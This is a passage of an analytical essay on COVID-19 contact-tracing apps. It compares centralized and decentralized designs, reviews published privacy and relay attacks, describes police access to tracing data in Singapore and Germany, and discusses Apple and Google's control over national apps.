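False alarms are also a bigger danger in a centralized design, according to Morio and colleagues. They compared ROBERT with Germany's app and the original DP-3T protocol using Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. They found 27 attack patterns in all and concluded that ROBERT was more vulnerable to attempts to send false warnings on a large scale. A patient using ROBERT uploads codes that other phones broadcast, so an attacker who controls one patient's phone can add codes collected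 all over a city. In the decentralized design, a false report warns only people whose phones received the patient's own codes. One of the study's four authors, Dennis Jackson, also belonged to the DP-3T group, but the difference follows from what each phone uploads. ROBERT's designers had claimed that decentralized systems were the ones with serious weaknesses against malicious users.

Accepting reports at first symptoms would make this weakness worse, because an attacker would no longer need a patient with a valid code. White and van Basshuysen could answer that a central operator can investigate a suspicious wave of reports and cancel the warnings. They also argued that central storage carries no greater privacy risk overall, since decentralized apps expose infected users to other people. That argument depends on how likely and how serious each kind of breach is.

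### Unmasking codes and contacts

The key that lets a central server warn Ben also lets it identify him wherever a receiver picks up his phone's codes. If the police put Bluetooth receivers around a square during a demonstration, they would collect thousands of codes that mean nothing on their own. With BlueTrace's key, the government could decrypt them into user IDs and look up the phone numbers, even if nobody in the square had tested positive or uploaded anything. Trieu and colleagues pointed out that a thief who stole the key could track users' phones in the same way.

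With ROBERT, the same operation gives a list of permanent pseudonyms. The authority could then see that a phone in the square today was also outside a particular clinic last week. To put names to the pseudonyms, it would have to record extra information when people registered, which the rules forbade. Vaudenay noted that the protections against such misuse are mostly legal. An operator can keep the key in tamper-resistant hardware, split it among several institutions, or change it regularly to limit the damage from a leak, but he saw no technical protection against a malicious server. He judged that such an attack would be very hard to carry out but disastrous if it succeeded, and that decentralized systems did not have this weakness.

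Inria's own researchers soon proposed a different design, DESIRE (Castelluccia, Bielova and colleagues, 2020), which moved most of ROBERT's operations onto the phones. Two phones that meet compute a secret token for that encounter. The server still calculates the risk, but it cannot link the token to either user.

The operator of a central server can also reconstruct part of the social graph. The server receives no contact records until someone reports an infection, so Vaudenay called it an exaggeration to say that centralized systems reveal the whole graph. When Anna uploads her BlueTrace log, the server receives records of her contacts with Ben and Carla. If 10,000 patients upload logs with 30 different people in each, the records could cover up to 300,000 people who never tested positive. Troncoso and colleagues wrote in their 2022 account that the server's data can be used to infer whom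 people met, when and for how long, even if they were never infected, as long as they came near someone who was.

The server can sometimes infer meetings between two healthy people too. Suppose another friend, Dan, joins Anna and Ben for lunch. Anna's log shows Ben's and Dan's codes over the same 45 minutes, so Ben and Dan were probably together, although neither has uploaded anything. ROBERT makes this much harder because, if its anonymous uploads work, the server gets only a list of exposed pseudonyms. An operator who could watch the network and break that anonymity could reconstruct the links between patients and their contacts, though Vaudenay thought this would take a lot of data mining.

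### Police access in Singapore and Germany

Singapore's government had assured the public that it would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data. Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, answered in his *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) that the Criminal Procedure Code allowed the police to obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether's. The next day, the minister responsible for the app, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament that he "had not thought of" the code when he gave his earlier assurance, according to the Singapore news site Mothership (2021). He added that phone and bank records were not exempt from the code either.

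On 8 January, in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government acknowledged its error and promised a law, but argued that barring the police from the data completely would not be in the public interest. Parliament passed the law in February under an urgent procedure. Under the Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), public agencies may use identifiable data only for contact tracing, and the police only for seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping, rape and drug offences punishable by death. The restriction overrides other laws. Officials who misuse the data face a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both. Ministers cannot add offences to the list by regulation, and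 agencies must delete the data once the systems are no longer needed.

Some members of parliament pointed to Australia, which had built its COVIDSafe app on BlueTrace but made it illegal to force anyone to hand over the data. In his *Wrap-Up Speech* (2021) on the bill, Tan replied that every country was different. He also said that the police had asked for TraceTogether data only once, for a murder in May 2020, and got nothing useful because the suspect did not have the app on his phone. In April 2022 Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, confirmed in his *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022) that there had been no further requests.

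The direct effect on users also seems to have been small. By May 2021, just over 1,100 of nearly five million users had asked to leave the system. But that month Singapore made TraceTogether the only way to check in at most public places, so the number who stayed is weak evidence of how much they trusted it.

The government shut the systems down in January 2024 and had deleted their data by 1 February, except for the contact-tracing data from the murder case. The police will keep that data indefinitely, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), because someone may challenge the conviction or sentence years later and the police might then have to disclose it. Tan had told parliament that the request for the data produced nothing useful.

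German police used data from the Luca app for a purpose other than contact tracing, although the country's Infection Protection Act already prohibited this. Guests used Luca, which was privately developed, to check in to restaurants and events by scanning a code. It did not record Bluetooth contacts, but it gave health offices a central way to obtain guest lists. Luca encrypted each visit so that nobody could read it unless both the venue and the health office cooperated.

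In November 2021 a man suffered a fatal fall after leaving a restaurant in Mainz, and the police wanted to find witnesses. According to Luca's operator, the local health office simulated an infection in the system so that the restaurant would release its data. The police then contacted 21 guests. When the case became public in January 2022, the Mainz prosecutors apologized and acknowledged that they had lacked a sufficient legal basis, and the state's data protection commissioner opened an investigation. Luca was designed so that neither the health office nor the restaurant could read the data alone, but the restaurant had no reason to suspect that the infection was invented.

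## What the decentralized design still revealed

With a decentralized app, the police had no central record of contacts to request. The design still leaked information, but mostly to people other than the police. Anyone could get the keys of users who had reported an infection and check them against recorded Bluetooth signals. A network operator could see a phone uploading data, and Google's software on Android phones separately sent out data. Someone who seized a phone could look for the keys stored on it.

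In *Analysis of DP3T*, Vaudenay (2020) raised many of these problems on 8 April, five days after the first DP-3T white paper appeared. He concluded that decentralization created more privacy threats than it solved. But when he compared the two designs a month later, he thought the decentralized one was clearly better at preventing the tracking of users in general, and the centralized one clearly better at hiding who was infected.

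### Working out who was infected

The simplest way to identify an infected person requires no equipment. If Carla has been near only one other person all week and her app warns her, she knows who was infected. Any app that warns people allows this. A determined user can identify more people by registering many accounts and using each one for a single meeting, so that a warning on one account points to one person. The operator of a central server can make this harder by limiting accounts. ROBERT also erases an account's record after a warning, so nobody can use the same account to identify one patient after another.

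In the decentralized design, Ben needs only one modified app. It records when and where it received each identifier, then checks the identifiers against the published keys. Nobody can detect this, because he only listens to broadcasts and downloads a public file. Vaudenay described a paparazzo who records a celebrity's identifiers with a strong antenna, and a "militia" whose members pool their recordings to find infected people. His later paper added hotels and shops, which could put a receiver beside the desk where customers give their names.

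Troncoso and colleagues accepted that their design allowed this but thought it put few people at risk. Friends and relatives would usually tell each other about a positive test anyway, and an attacker would struggle to identify a stranger. The remaining risk was among people who see each other regularly without being close, such as supermarket cashiers and passengers who take the same bus every day. The team added that identifying patients in this way would probably break data-protection law, though that is a weaker defence than the technical one the team had wanted against governments.

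Published keys also let someone with several receivers track an infected person's movements. Baumgärtner, Dmitrienko and colleagues tested this in Darmstadt, Germany, for *Mind the GAP* (2020). They used ordinary smartphones as receivers at six places, including the city hall, a police station, a clinic and a pub. Two testers walked through the city with phones that simulated the Apple–Google protocol.

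The recordings looked random until the team applied the testers' daily keys, as if both had tested positive. The team could then see when each tester reached and left every place. One started and finished in the same residential area, passing the clinic and the police station on the way. The two also left the city hall at about the same time and spent the same period at the pub, so they probably knew each other. Changing the key each day should prevent anyone from linking a user's movements across days, but an infected user uploads up to 14 keys, and a regular commute can reveal which ones belong to the same person.

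The team estimated that 395 to 465 receivers along Darmstadt's tram lines, main roads and stations could monitor much of the traffic in the city of 160,000 people. But at the German infection rate that the paper quotes for mid-October 2020, about 73 residents would test positive in a week. If one in ten of them uploaded keys, as in Germany as a whole, the network could track only about seven people. A shop would need only one receiver to find out which of its customers had been infected.

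Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues argued in *Privacy Guarantees of BLE Contact Tracing* (2021) that most attacks of this kind required too many resources to be realistic. They studied Virginia's app, COVIDWISE, and one of them was a Google researcher. They ranked attackers from a passer-by to an organized criminal group, and found that neighbours, and stalkers with fewer than ten receivers, would learn nothing sensitive. They also tested a known way of tracking people who are not infected, which works if a phone changes its identifier and its Bluetooth address at different times. In about 11,000 identifier-address pairs captured from two iPhones over three days, the two always changed together.

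That is good evidence for those phones. The ranking is less convincing because it leaves out the shop with one receiver and a list of customers' names. Ahmed and colleagues also counted it as a protection that the published keys were hard to obtain, but Baumgärtner and colleagues had already obtained one from the German app's official server without permission to use the Apple–Google framework.

DP-3T's designers proposed two ways to reduce the leak. One was their unlinkable version, which required a much larger download. The other was to split each identifier into pieces and broadcast them separately, so that a receiver would need several pieces to reconstruct it. With the right settings, a phone within 5 metres would almost always succeed in five minutes, while an ordinary receiver 16 metres away would fail more than 99% of the time. Splitting identifiers would probably have required changes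 to phones' Bluetooth chips. The Apple–Google framework used daily keys and broadcast each identifier whole, so part of the leak came from engineering choices rather than decentralization itself. But neither measure would reliably protect a customer who stands at a shop counter for several minutes.

### False contacts

A Bluetooth broadcast carries no proof of where it came from. An attacker can record a phone's identifier and broadcast it later (a replay attack) or forward it at once to another place (a relay attack). If the phone's owner later uploads her keys, people who were never near her may get a warning. Vaudenay imagined a student who wants an exam cancelled, buys identifiers that someone recorded in a hospital waiting room, and broadcasts them near the professor. A decentralized system makes identifiers easier to trade, because buyers can check the public list of keys and pay only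 for those that belong to infected people.

Baumgärtner and colleagues built a relay in Darmstadt and two other German cities from Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers. With an early DP-3T sample app, they made phones 40 km apart register a contact. Their test of Germany's official app was more artificial. They took a published key, generated that person's old identifiers and set back the receiving phone's clock so it would accept them. The app reported an exposure, which the team had deliberately kept low-risk. So the official app could not distinguish a relayed identifier from a genuine one, but the test doesn't show that an attacker could trigger large numbers of public warnings.

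To estimate the effort this would take, the team counted about 30 identifiers a minute in Frankfurt's main station. At October 2020 infection rates, eight relay devices in places that busy would hold, on average, one valid identifier from an infected person at any moment. This assumes that every infected user uploads keys. The German app also ignored encounters shorter than 10 minutes, so each victim would have to stay near a device for at least that long. The framework's two-hour tolerance lets the attacker keep broadcasting an identifier after its owner has left.

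A shorter tolerance would limit the damage but not stop a live relay. Vaudenay suggested that the two phones exchange messages and compare their locations. He later advised against using location, because such a protocol could leave proof that someone had been in a particular place. DP-3T's designers avoided location data and two-way connections, and accepted that one-way broadcasts could not prevent live relays.

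### What an upload gives away

Only people with a positive test upload keys. Encryption hides the keys from the network, but not the fact that Anna's phone has sent something to the upload server. Her internet provider, or whoever runs the Wi-Fi in her office, could infer that she is infected.

DP-3T's dummy uploads, which the server ignores, were meant to prevent this. If one user in 1,000 uploads keys in a given week and every phone sends one dummy a week, an observer who sees a single upload has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of having found a patient. The server also has to publish new keys in batches at set times, since otherwise the observer could check whether the list grew just after Anna's upload.

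This proved harder in practice, as Troncoso and colleagues explained in 2022. To make dummies indistinguishable from real uploads, designers have to know when people upload, and for a new kind of service they often didn't. Real uploads might cluster in the hours when health offices phone patients with their codes. They might also come on consecutive days, because early versions of the Apple–Google framework withheld each day's key until it expired, so most apps made another upload the next day. Sending a large number of dummies would hide these patterns but use up battery and data.

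The team settled for plausible deniability. An observer may suspect that Anna's upload was real, but she can say it was a dummy. Troncoso and colleagues acknowledged that academics typically consider this a weak guarantee, and judged that it often suffices in practice. It probably does against an internet provider that knows nothing else about Anna, though it helps her much less against an employer who sees the upload on the morning she calls in sick.

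Dummy uploads also don't hide a real upload from the server's operator. Most apps relied on the operator not to log internet addresses. They also had to rely on firewalls and other cloud equipment, which can keep logs outside the app designers' control.

### Google's software and the phone itself

On Android, the exposure-notification function was part of Google Play Services, which runs in the background on most Android phones. In *Contact Tracing App Privacy*, Leith and Farrell (2020) measured what Google Play Services and nine European health apps sent. They removed the security restrictions from a Pixel 2 phone and decrypted its traffic by routing it through a laptop that posed as the destination server. They also switched off every other Google service and setting they could find.

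The health authorities' apps generally behaved well, and the researchers called those of Germany, Switzerland, Austria and Italy exemplary. Latvia's app sent Google data about how people used it, which might show that someone was lingering over the pages about testing. The researchers were far more worried about Google Play Services, which contacted Google about every 20 minutes and sent details that included the phone number, the hardware and SIM serial numbers and the user's email address. Each connection also revealed the phone's IP address, which roughly indicates its location, so Google could have tracked users' movements, though the measurements don't show that it did.

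Google replied that such data collection was "an industry practice", and confirmed that users could opt out only by disabling Play Services. The Irish Times' *Trinity researchers question data sent from Google phone apps* described the practice as long-standing and unrelated to the Irish app. So installing a health app probably changed little about what Google received from most Android users. But *Google/Apple Exposure Notification Due Diligence* pointed out that people who had avoided Play Services had to accept it if they wanted the app.

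A mistake in Google's code caused a more direct leak. Android phones wrote every identifier they sent or received into the system log, a diagnostic record, according to *Why Google Should Stop Logging Contact-Tracing Data* by the privacy-analysis firm AppCensus. Apps from Google's store could not normally read the log, but many apps that manufacturers install before sale could. A Samsung Galaxy A11 came with 89 apps that could read it.

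A company that collected one phone's log could check the phone's own identifiers against the published keys to see whether its owner had reported an infection. With logs from many phones, it could work out which owners had met, rebuilding part of the social graph that DP-3T's designers had kept off the server. iPhone users were at risk too, because nearby Android phones logged their identifiers.

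AppCensus reported the flaw on 19 February 2021, and Google decided it was not serious enough to earn a reward. AppCensus co-founder Joel Reardon said that deleting one line of code would fix it, according to The Markup's *Google Promised Its Contact Tracing App Was Completely Private—But It Wasn’t* (2021). When The Markup asked in late April, Google said it had begun sending out a fix several weeks earlier. AppCensus had found no app that collected the data, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2021-31815* (2021), a public record of the flaw, rates its severity as low. AppCensus called it an implementation error, not a flaw in decentralized tracing. That is fair, but a design that stores sensitive records on phones still depends on the phones' software to keep those records private.

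Someone who took the phone could also find evidence of where its owner had been. Vaudenay gave the example of a burglary in which a Bluetooth sensor picks up the burglar's identifier. For two weeks afterwards, the police could search suspects' phones for the key that produced it. A phone in a centralized system would not hold this evidence, because it erases its own codes after using them. With BlueTrace, however, the police could have the server's operator decrypt the code, and would not need a suspect first. Searching a phone for keys may take some skill. Ahmed and colleagues found none in the logs of the phones they examined, but Baumgärtner and colleagues extracted every stored key from a Pixel 3 after removing its security restrictions.

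### Many small fires or one large one

White and van Basshuysen used weaknesses like these to dispute the claim that decentralized apps were "privacy preserving by design". They borrowed a distinction from safety engineering between removing a hazard, as fireproof materials do, and guarding against it, as a sprinkler system does. Sprinklers can fail, so a fireproof building is safer if all else is equal. Supporters of decentralized apps believed their design removed the privacy hazard, while a central server left it in place and needed laws, courts and auditors to guard against it. White and van Basshuysen replied that decentralized apps could also leak private information, through many small breaches instead of one large one.

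They then compared the two risks, treating each as the probability of a breach multiplied by its severity. They thought breaches of decentralized apps were likely, since any user could try to identify infected people, while misuse of a central server would be very difficult and would probably require a malicious government. They found neither kind of breach clearly more severe, partly because some people in a survey feared tech-savvy strangers more than the authorities. They also expected central matching to control the virus better, so they thought a decentralized app would be worth choosing only if it were clearly safer, and they concluded that it wasn't.

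The main reply is that the decentralized design exposes fewer people. To learn that Anna is infected, an attacker needs a recording of her identifiers from before her upload, and that recording reveals nothing about people who never upload. Troncoso and colleagues wrote that their protocol fully protects users who do not test positive. The operator of a central server, by contrast, can link every user's codes. Even Vaudenay thought that published keys leaked little compared with a misused central key, though the leak was easier to exploit.

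Frequent small leaks are not automatically worse than a small chance of a very large one. As a rough example, if an app has five million users, 10,000 of them upload keys, and attackers identify 1% of those, then 100 people are exposed. A centralized app with five million users would have the same expected number of victims if the probability of a breach exposing all of them were one in 50,000. This calculation treats every exposure as equally harmful, and many misuses of a central server would affect far fewer people.

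White and van Basshuysen also underestimated how easily an authority could misuse a central server, at least for BlueTrace. Singapore's police could get TraceTogether data without a malicious government or any extra records. Their argument fits ROBERT better, because its server held no phone numbers, but it also depends on the untested claim that central matching is more effective.

Decentralized apps were not inherently safe. Decentralization removed the record of contacts that a single institution could search, but it exposed infected users to identification by the people around them. Most users never uploaded a key, and for them the decentralized design was clearly safer. For someone who tested positive, the better design depended on whether they had more to fear from their neighbours or from the state.

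## Apple and Google's control of the phone, and governments' objections

Decentralized apps kept contact records away from governments, but most of them depended on Apple and Google. The two companies decided which apps could use their exposure-notification framework, and an app without it barely worked on an iPhone. In April 2020 Germany, France and Britain wanted a central server. Germany and Britain gave up the idea, at least partly because of the iPhone problem, but France went ahead. Some designers of the decentralized system also came to object to how much power the companies had.

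### Why an app needed the companies' help

An exposure-notification app has to send and receive codes all day, even when the phone is locked. Ordinary iPhone apps could not do this reliably because iOS restricted Bluetooth for apps that were not open on the screen. Busvine and Rinke (2020) explained in *Germany flips on smartphone contact tracing, backs Apple and Google* that users of a central app would have had to keep their iPhones unlocked with the app in the foreground, which was inconvenient and drained the battery. According to Troncoso and colleagues, another Apple programming interface allowed more Bluetooth use in the background, but it worked only with Apple's own type of signal, so iPhones could not have exchanged codes with Android phones.

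A country that built a decentralized app by itself would have run into the same limit. The framework that Apple and Google announced on 10 April 2020 avoided this limit, but they offered it only to apps that matched contacts on the phone. Apple could have lifted the limit for centralized apps too, but refused. Bloomberg's *France Says Apple Bluetooth Policy Is Blocking Virus Tracker* describes the limit as a privacy protection against apps that would move the data off the phone.

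DP-3T's designers accepted that the exchange of codes over Bluetooth had to be part of the operating system. Only the operating system could guarantee a reliable exchange, save battery and change the phone's Bluetooth address. But they thought the framework "went beyond the necessary integration" because it also controlled how apps could calculate a user's risk.

### The terms

To use the framework, governments had to accept contracts. The terms that Google (2020) issued on 4 May set these conditions:

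- A government health authority, or a developer acting for one, publishes the app. Each country gets one app, unless it has a regional approach or Google permits another.
- The app serves only the response to COVID-19. Nobody may use it for law enforcement or to punish people, for example by enforcing an individual's quarantine.
- Users must consent before using the app and be able to uninstall it. They don't have to provide personal data to receive warnings.
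- The app may not ask for access to the phone's location or collect information that would identify or track it precisely.
- The authority collects only the minimum data it needs. It may keep infected users' keys for 30 days, and may not use the system to link specific people together.

The terms also barred apps from collecting the codes that phones received, so a health authority could not do the matching itself. Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) confirms that matching happens only on the user's phone.

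Apple's conditions were similar. According to iDrop News' *Health Organizations Will Have to Agree to These Strict Rules to Use*, they also prohibited apps from requesting the user's contacts or photos and from exchanging data with other apps, even those of the same health authority. Apple gave each approved developer an "entitlement", a digital permission it could withdraw if the app broke the rules. According to Linux Foundation Public Health's *Getting Started*, a national or state health authority had to send both companies a letter on official letterhead to get one. Colin McKay of Google told a Canadian parliamentary hearing on 21 May that Google needed to make sure governments respected its terms before it rolled the framework out to their apps (openparliament.ca, 2020).

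According to VentureBeat's *Apple and Google prohibit location tracking in new contact tracing guidelines*, the companies said they allowed only one app per country to avoid fragmentation and increase adoption. Two competing apps could each have had too few users, but the rule also meant that the companies had to decide who could represent a country.

Google's terms also state that the company has "no role in determining the purposes" for which an app processes personal data, and that the health authority alone is responsible for obeying data-protection law. That describes who handles the data, but the same terms allow only one purpose and prohibit several ways of pursuing it. They don't specify which country's law applies to disputes with governments outside the United States.

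### Germany changes course

On Friday 24 April 2020, the German government still supported PEPP-PT, the consortium that favoured a central server. On Sunday, health minister Jens Spahn and Helge Braun, who ran Chancellor Angela Merkel's office, announced a "strongly decentralised" app. They said it should be voluntary, secure and consistent with data protection, and that its main purpose was to recognize and break chains of infection. A senior government source told Busvine and Rinke that the government had no alternative because PEPP-PT needed Apple to change the iPhone's settings and Apple refused.

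PEPP-PT had other problems besides Apple's refusal. Partners had left, hundreds of scientists had warned against central storage, and Germany's information-security agency had found 49 errors in the consortium's Android app, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation. Critics cited the decentralized Swiss and Austrian apps as better examples in an open letter to Spahn, published by the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club. The day before the announcement, Fraunhofer HHI, a research institute in PEPP-PT, learned that it was off the project. Its head, Thomas Wiegand, blamed "grave errors" in the consortium's communication. DW's *Germany U-turns on coronavirus app* (2020) attributes the reversal to pressure over privacy. That pressure might have been enough by itself, but Apple's refusal meant that Germany could not wait for it to pass.

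The government still wanted to collect other data. Busvine and Rinke reported that users would be able to share their phone numbers or symptoms with health authorities if they chose to. Fraunhofer, the institute's parent organization, offered its own components to let users volunteer data for pandemic research (Fraunhofer 2020).

### France keeps its own app

In the week of 20 April, France's digital minister, Cédric O, told Bloomberg that he had asked Apple to remove the Bluetooth limit so that France could build a "sovereign European health solution" connected to its health system. Ministers were making no progress with Apple. On 5 May, O complained on French television that a company doing so well was not helping a government in a crisis. He also said that overseeing health care was a matter for governments, "not necessarily for big American companies", according to NDTV's *France accuses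 Apple of refusing help with StopCovid app*.

In *Projet StopCovid* (2020), a press pack dated 21 May, the French government gave privacy as one of its reasons for rejecting the framework. It argued that because every phone downloads the keys of infected users, a medical diagnosis circulates to everyone, even if it is encrypted, and that people had already published ways to attack such a system. Vaudenay and others had described this leak, so the objection was real, although France's own server could link all of a user's codes.

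The government's other reason was sovereignty. It considered protecting people's health the state's job alone, so it wanted to define the algorithm itself and give the health authority all the statistical data it needed to improve its work. It cited the National Digital Council, an advisory body, which had recommended a single app specified by the state. The council had also proposed a steering committee of members of parliament, researchers and citizens with the power to stop the app.

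France was able to refuse partly because relatively few people there bought iPhones. NDTV cites figures from Kantar, a market-research company, that put Android at 78.8% of the French market in early 2020 and Apple at 21.1%. If the phones in use had the same split and people mixed at random, about 62% of encounters would involve two Android phones (0.788²). Missing every encounter involving an iPhone would then be a serious loss, but the app could still detect up to 62% of encounters between its users.

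### Britain tests both designs

England's NHSX also built a centralized app. After a test at an air force base, it began a trial on the Isle of Wight, off England's south coast, as Digital Health's *Covid-19* (2020) reported. Health and council staff could use the app from 5 May and other residents from 7 May, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Coronavirus test, track and trace plan launched on Isle of Wight*. Officials planned to extend the app to the rest of the country within weeks.

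On 18 June the government gave up the central app. Buchan (2020) reported in *Coronavirus* that it had detected 4% of contacts on iPhones and 75% on Android phones, while a version using the Apple–Google framework detected 99% on both. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said, "Our app won't work because Apple won't change their system." He added that the government had begun building the Apple–Google version in May so that it could test both.

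These figures show how much access to the phone's operating system mattered. They do not show that decentralized matching detects contacts better, because a centralized app with the same Bluetooth access could presumably have detected as many phones.

The UK government's *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced* states that the framework did not yet estimate distance "in the way required". According to Inquirer Technology's *Britain scraps virus tracing app for Google-Apple system* (2020), Hancock called estimating distance "mission critical". Officials believed that their own app estimated distance better and agreed to share that work with Apple and Google. Britain switched to the framework anyway, because it could not fix the iPhone problem without Apple.

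### Complaints from governments that used the framework

Some US health officials also objected. *Governments divided over Apple and Google’s approach to contact tracing*, from Cult of Mac, cites a May 2020 Bloomberg report that apps "from France to Australia to North Dakota" were struggling with the companies' restrictions. Some officials felt forced to use the framework though they were unsure it was the right approach. The framework prevented them from collecting information they could have used to follow the wider spread of the virus and plan reopenings. North Dakota built a second app for exposure notification instead of adding the framework to its main one.

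In late May 2020, the ministers responsible for digital policy in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Portugal argued in a joint article in European newspapers that elected governments should decide which technology was acceptable for their citizens, and that companies should not impose technical standards on them. France was building a centralized app, but the other four governments chose Apple and Google's framework, so their complaint can't have been only about wanting a central server.

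### The blocked update of April 2021

The app for England and Wales let people check in to a restaurant or shop by scanning a QR code at the entrance. The phone kept the list of visits. If local authorities declared a venue a hotspot, the phone checked its list and warned the user if the venue was on it.

In April 2021 the health service wanted to automate this with an update that would have asked users who tested positive to upload their venue histories. If several infected people had been to the same place, other visitors could then be advised to book a test. Apple and Google blocked the update, as Meyer (2021) reported in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles with blockage of English COVID contact-tracing*. According to 9to5Google, the companies decided that the update broke their ban on sharing location data with a health authority, although uploading was optional. The health department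 said only that it had delayed the feature and was still talking to its partners.

The companies' decision had some basis, because a list of the pubs, clinics and places of worship that someone has visited can reveal as much as GPS data. But the update would have collected this list only from infected users who agreed, and human tracers were already asking patients where they had been for the same purpose. Scotland did much the same thing with a separate check-in app, which had let users share their visits since December 2020. Apple and Google's rules did not apply to that app because it did not use their framework. The rules stopped England from collecting visit histories through its exposure-notification app, but it could still have collected them through a separate one.

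### The data that health authorities lost

The officials complained mostly about data. British officials had hoped that a central database would show where cases were rising. Emily Taylor, who ran the cyber-intelligence company Oxford Information Labs, told Inquirer Technology that the Apple–Google system would not help anyone understand infection hot spots or identify a second wave.

The companies answered that the framework had a narrower purpose, and Google's *Exposure Notification API launches to support public health agencies* gives its specific goal as rapid notification. Privacy advocates also raised the danger of function creep. The academics' joint statement had warned that using a tracing app for surveillance would "catastrophically hamper trust" in the app. Kate Allen of Amnesty International UK welcomed the British switch because the state would no longer collect people's data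 centrally.

Matching on the phone caused only part of this loss of information. Bluetooth contacts do not show where people met, so a central server could have mapped hot spots only if users also supplied their locations. A decentralized app could have asked for locations too, but Apple and Google had separately banned location data. Health authorities could also look for local outbreaks in test results, which did not depend on an app.

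By September 2020, Google and Apple listed self-reports and clinical diagnoses among the types of case their framework could handle, so it did not rule out the early warnings that White and van Basshuysen wanted. However, health authorities still could not check such reports by looking for clusters.

### Who should decide

O thought that a foreign company should not be able to overrule a government on health policy, an objection that would still apply if the framework had given France every statistic it wanted. French voters could remove a minister, and parliament was due to debate and vote on StopCovid on 27 May 2020, but neither voters nor parliament could overturn Apple's decision about Bluetooth.

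Apple and Google replied that they had consulted health officials, governments, scientists and privacy groups around the world. They offered the framework only to public health authorities and promised not to make money from it. Governments could refuse it, as France did, although the British trial showed that refusing could have serious drawbacks. But governments had no vote in the companies' decisions, and the companies kept control over when to end the system, as Wehealth learned in 2023.

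A better defence is that Apple and Google supply phones to almost every country. If Apple had let a French app run Bluetooth constantly and send the contacts it recorded to a server, other governments would have asked for the same permission, including some that might have used it against dissidents. Bloomberg compared the dispute to the FBI's demand that Apple build a way into locked iPhones, which Apple resisted as a dangerous precedent. Apple could have granted the permission only to governments it trusted, but deciding which governments to trust would have been a greater political power than the one O objected to.

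Privacy advocates mostly accepted the companies' power because they feared government control more. When Apple and Google blocked the English update, Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights group, said that their ability to do so "should make us concerned". But he also worried that the government was ready to take personal data and treated safeguards as bureaucracy. Singapore's reversal on police access to TraceTogether data partly supports his argument, since Google's terms ruled out police use from the start.

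### Adjusting an app on someone else's system

Health authorities also found it hard to change how their apps worked. The most detailed account comes from DP-3T's designers, who did not want a central server themselves.

One drawback of Apple and Google's control was that warnings in Switzerland, Spain, Portugal and Estonia could be delayed by up to eight hours until the companies let apps add up a person's exposure over a day. The delay mattered because apps were supposed to be faster than human tracers.

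Apple also did not support older phones such as the iPhone 6 until six months after the framework's release. Troncoso and colleagues reported that a "non-negligible" number of people lost interest in the app as a result. Some other old versions of iOS supported the framework but did not reliably wake the app to download new keys.

Apple and Google's framework at first withheld each day's key until the day was over, to prevent attackers from rebroadcasting a patient's codes. Most apps therefore made a second upload the next day. They did this without asking the user again, so developers had to redesign the authorization check that lets only people with a positive test upload keys. With the second upload, national teams also had to manage a new risk that someone could misuse the authorization to send false keys.

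Apple and Google replied that health authorities could still set the thresholds for time and distance. That was true, but authorities could use only the measurements and calculations that the framework provided. When Switzerland wanted to catch more exposures in July 2020, it could change a setting, but to add up exposure over a day, it needed a workaround or a new version of the framework from the companies.

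Privacy advocates wanted some of this rigidity because a health authority that can freely change what its app collects can also expand the app beyond its original purpose. That risk is a good reason to block venue uploads, but not to delay support for old phones or prevent an app from adding up minutes of exposure. Venue warnings did not require a central list of visits. Troncoso and colleagues noted that decentralized technology could also warn people who had been to the same place as an infected person.

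### Protecting privacy while concentrating power

Michael Veale, a member of the DP-3T team who had criticized PEPP-PT, argued in the Guardian in July 2020 that the main problem with the Apple–Google system was the companies' power over people, rather than privacy. Companies that control the software on billions of phones can decide what those phones calculate and which institutions may use the results, even if the data never leave the phones. Cryptography can keep the companies from seeing who met whom, but it does not give anyone else a say in how the system works.

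Tamar Sharon, a philosopher at Radboud University, made a related argument in *Blind-sided by privacy?* (2020). She accepted that the framework protected privacy well, but worried that this success was distracting people from the companies' influence over health policy. She argued that a company may deserve its position in the phone market for making good phones, but that this gives it no right to shape health policy, where it has neither expertise nor a public mandate. If companies extend their influence in this way often enough, public services may come to depend on a few of them and adopt their priorities.

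The history of the apps supports much of this. Apple and Google determined how more than 40 apps worked, helped end two governments' plans for a central server, and stopped a feature that the English health service wanted, all without needing any contact records. Data-protection law does little to limit this kind of power, because it mainly governs those who process personal data, and Google's terms assigned that role to the health authorities. It is less clear whether the companies' priorities displaced those of health experts, since the companies added several functions that epidemiologists had asked for, though on their own schedule.

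Troncoso and colleagues, including Veale, wrote in 2022 that Apple and Google's involvement quickly created an international standard and paid for software that no single health ministry could have put on every phone. It also meant that the two companies decided "which DCT [digital contact tracing] applications were permitted and how they could operate". The team wanted governments to develop more of their own software and infrastructure, and wanted phones designed so that Apple and Google would not have sole control over how apps reach users, update themselves and send notifications. They cited the EU's Digital Markets Act, which provides for app stores run by other companies, as a sign of political interest.

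Allowing other app stores would not have solved the Bluetooth problem, because iOS itself imposed the limit. Opening Bluetooth access as well would have helped every national app, including the centralized ones. If the law had forced Apple to give any health authority full use of Bluetooth in April 2020, Germany could have kept PEPP-PT, and Veale would have had to rely on courts and parliaments to prevent the surveillance he feared.

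## Adoption, and the steps that depended on people

Even with full access to a phone's Bluetooth, an app depended on people to break a chain of infection. Anna and Ben both had to install it and keep its tracing switched on. Anna had to take a test, get permission to upload her keys and agree to do so. Ben then had to act on the warning. Some people dropped out at every step, and the losses compounded.

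### Installing the app and leaving it on

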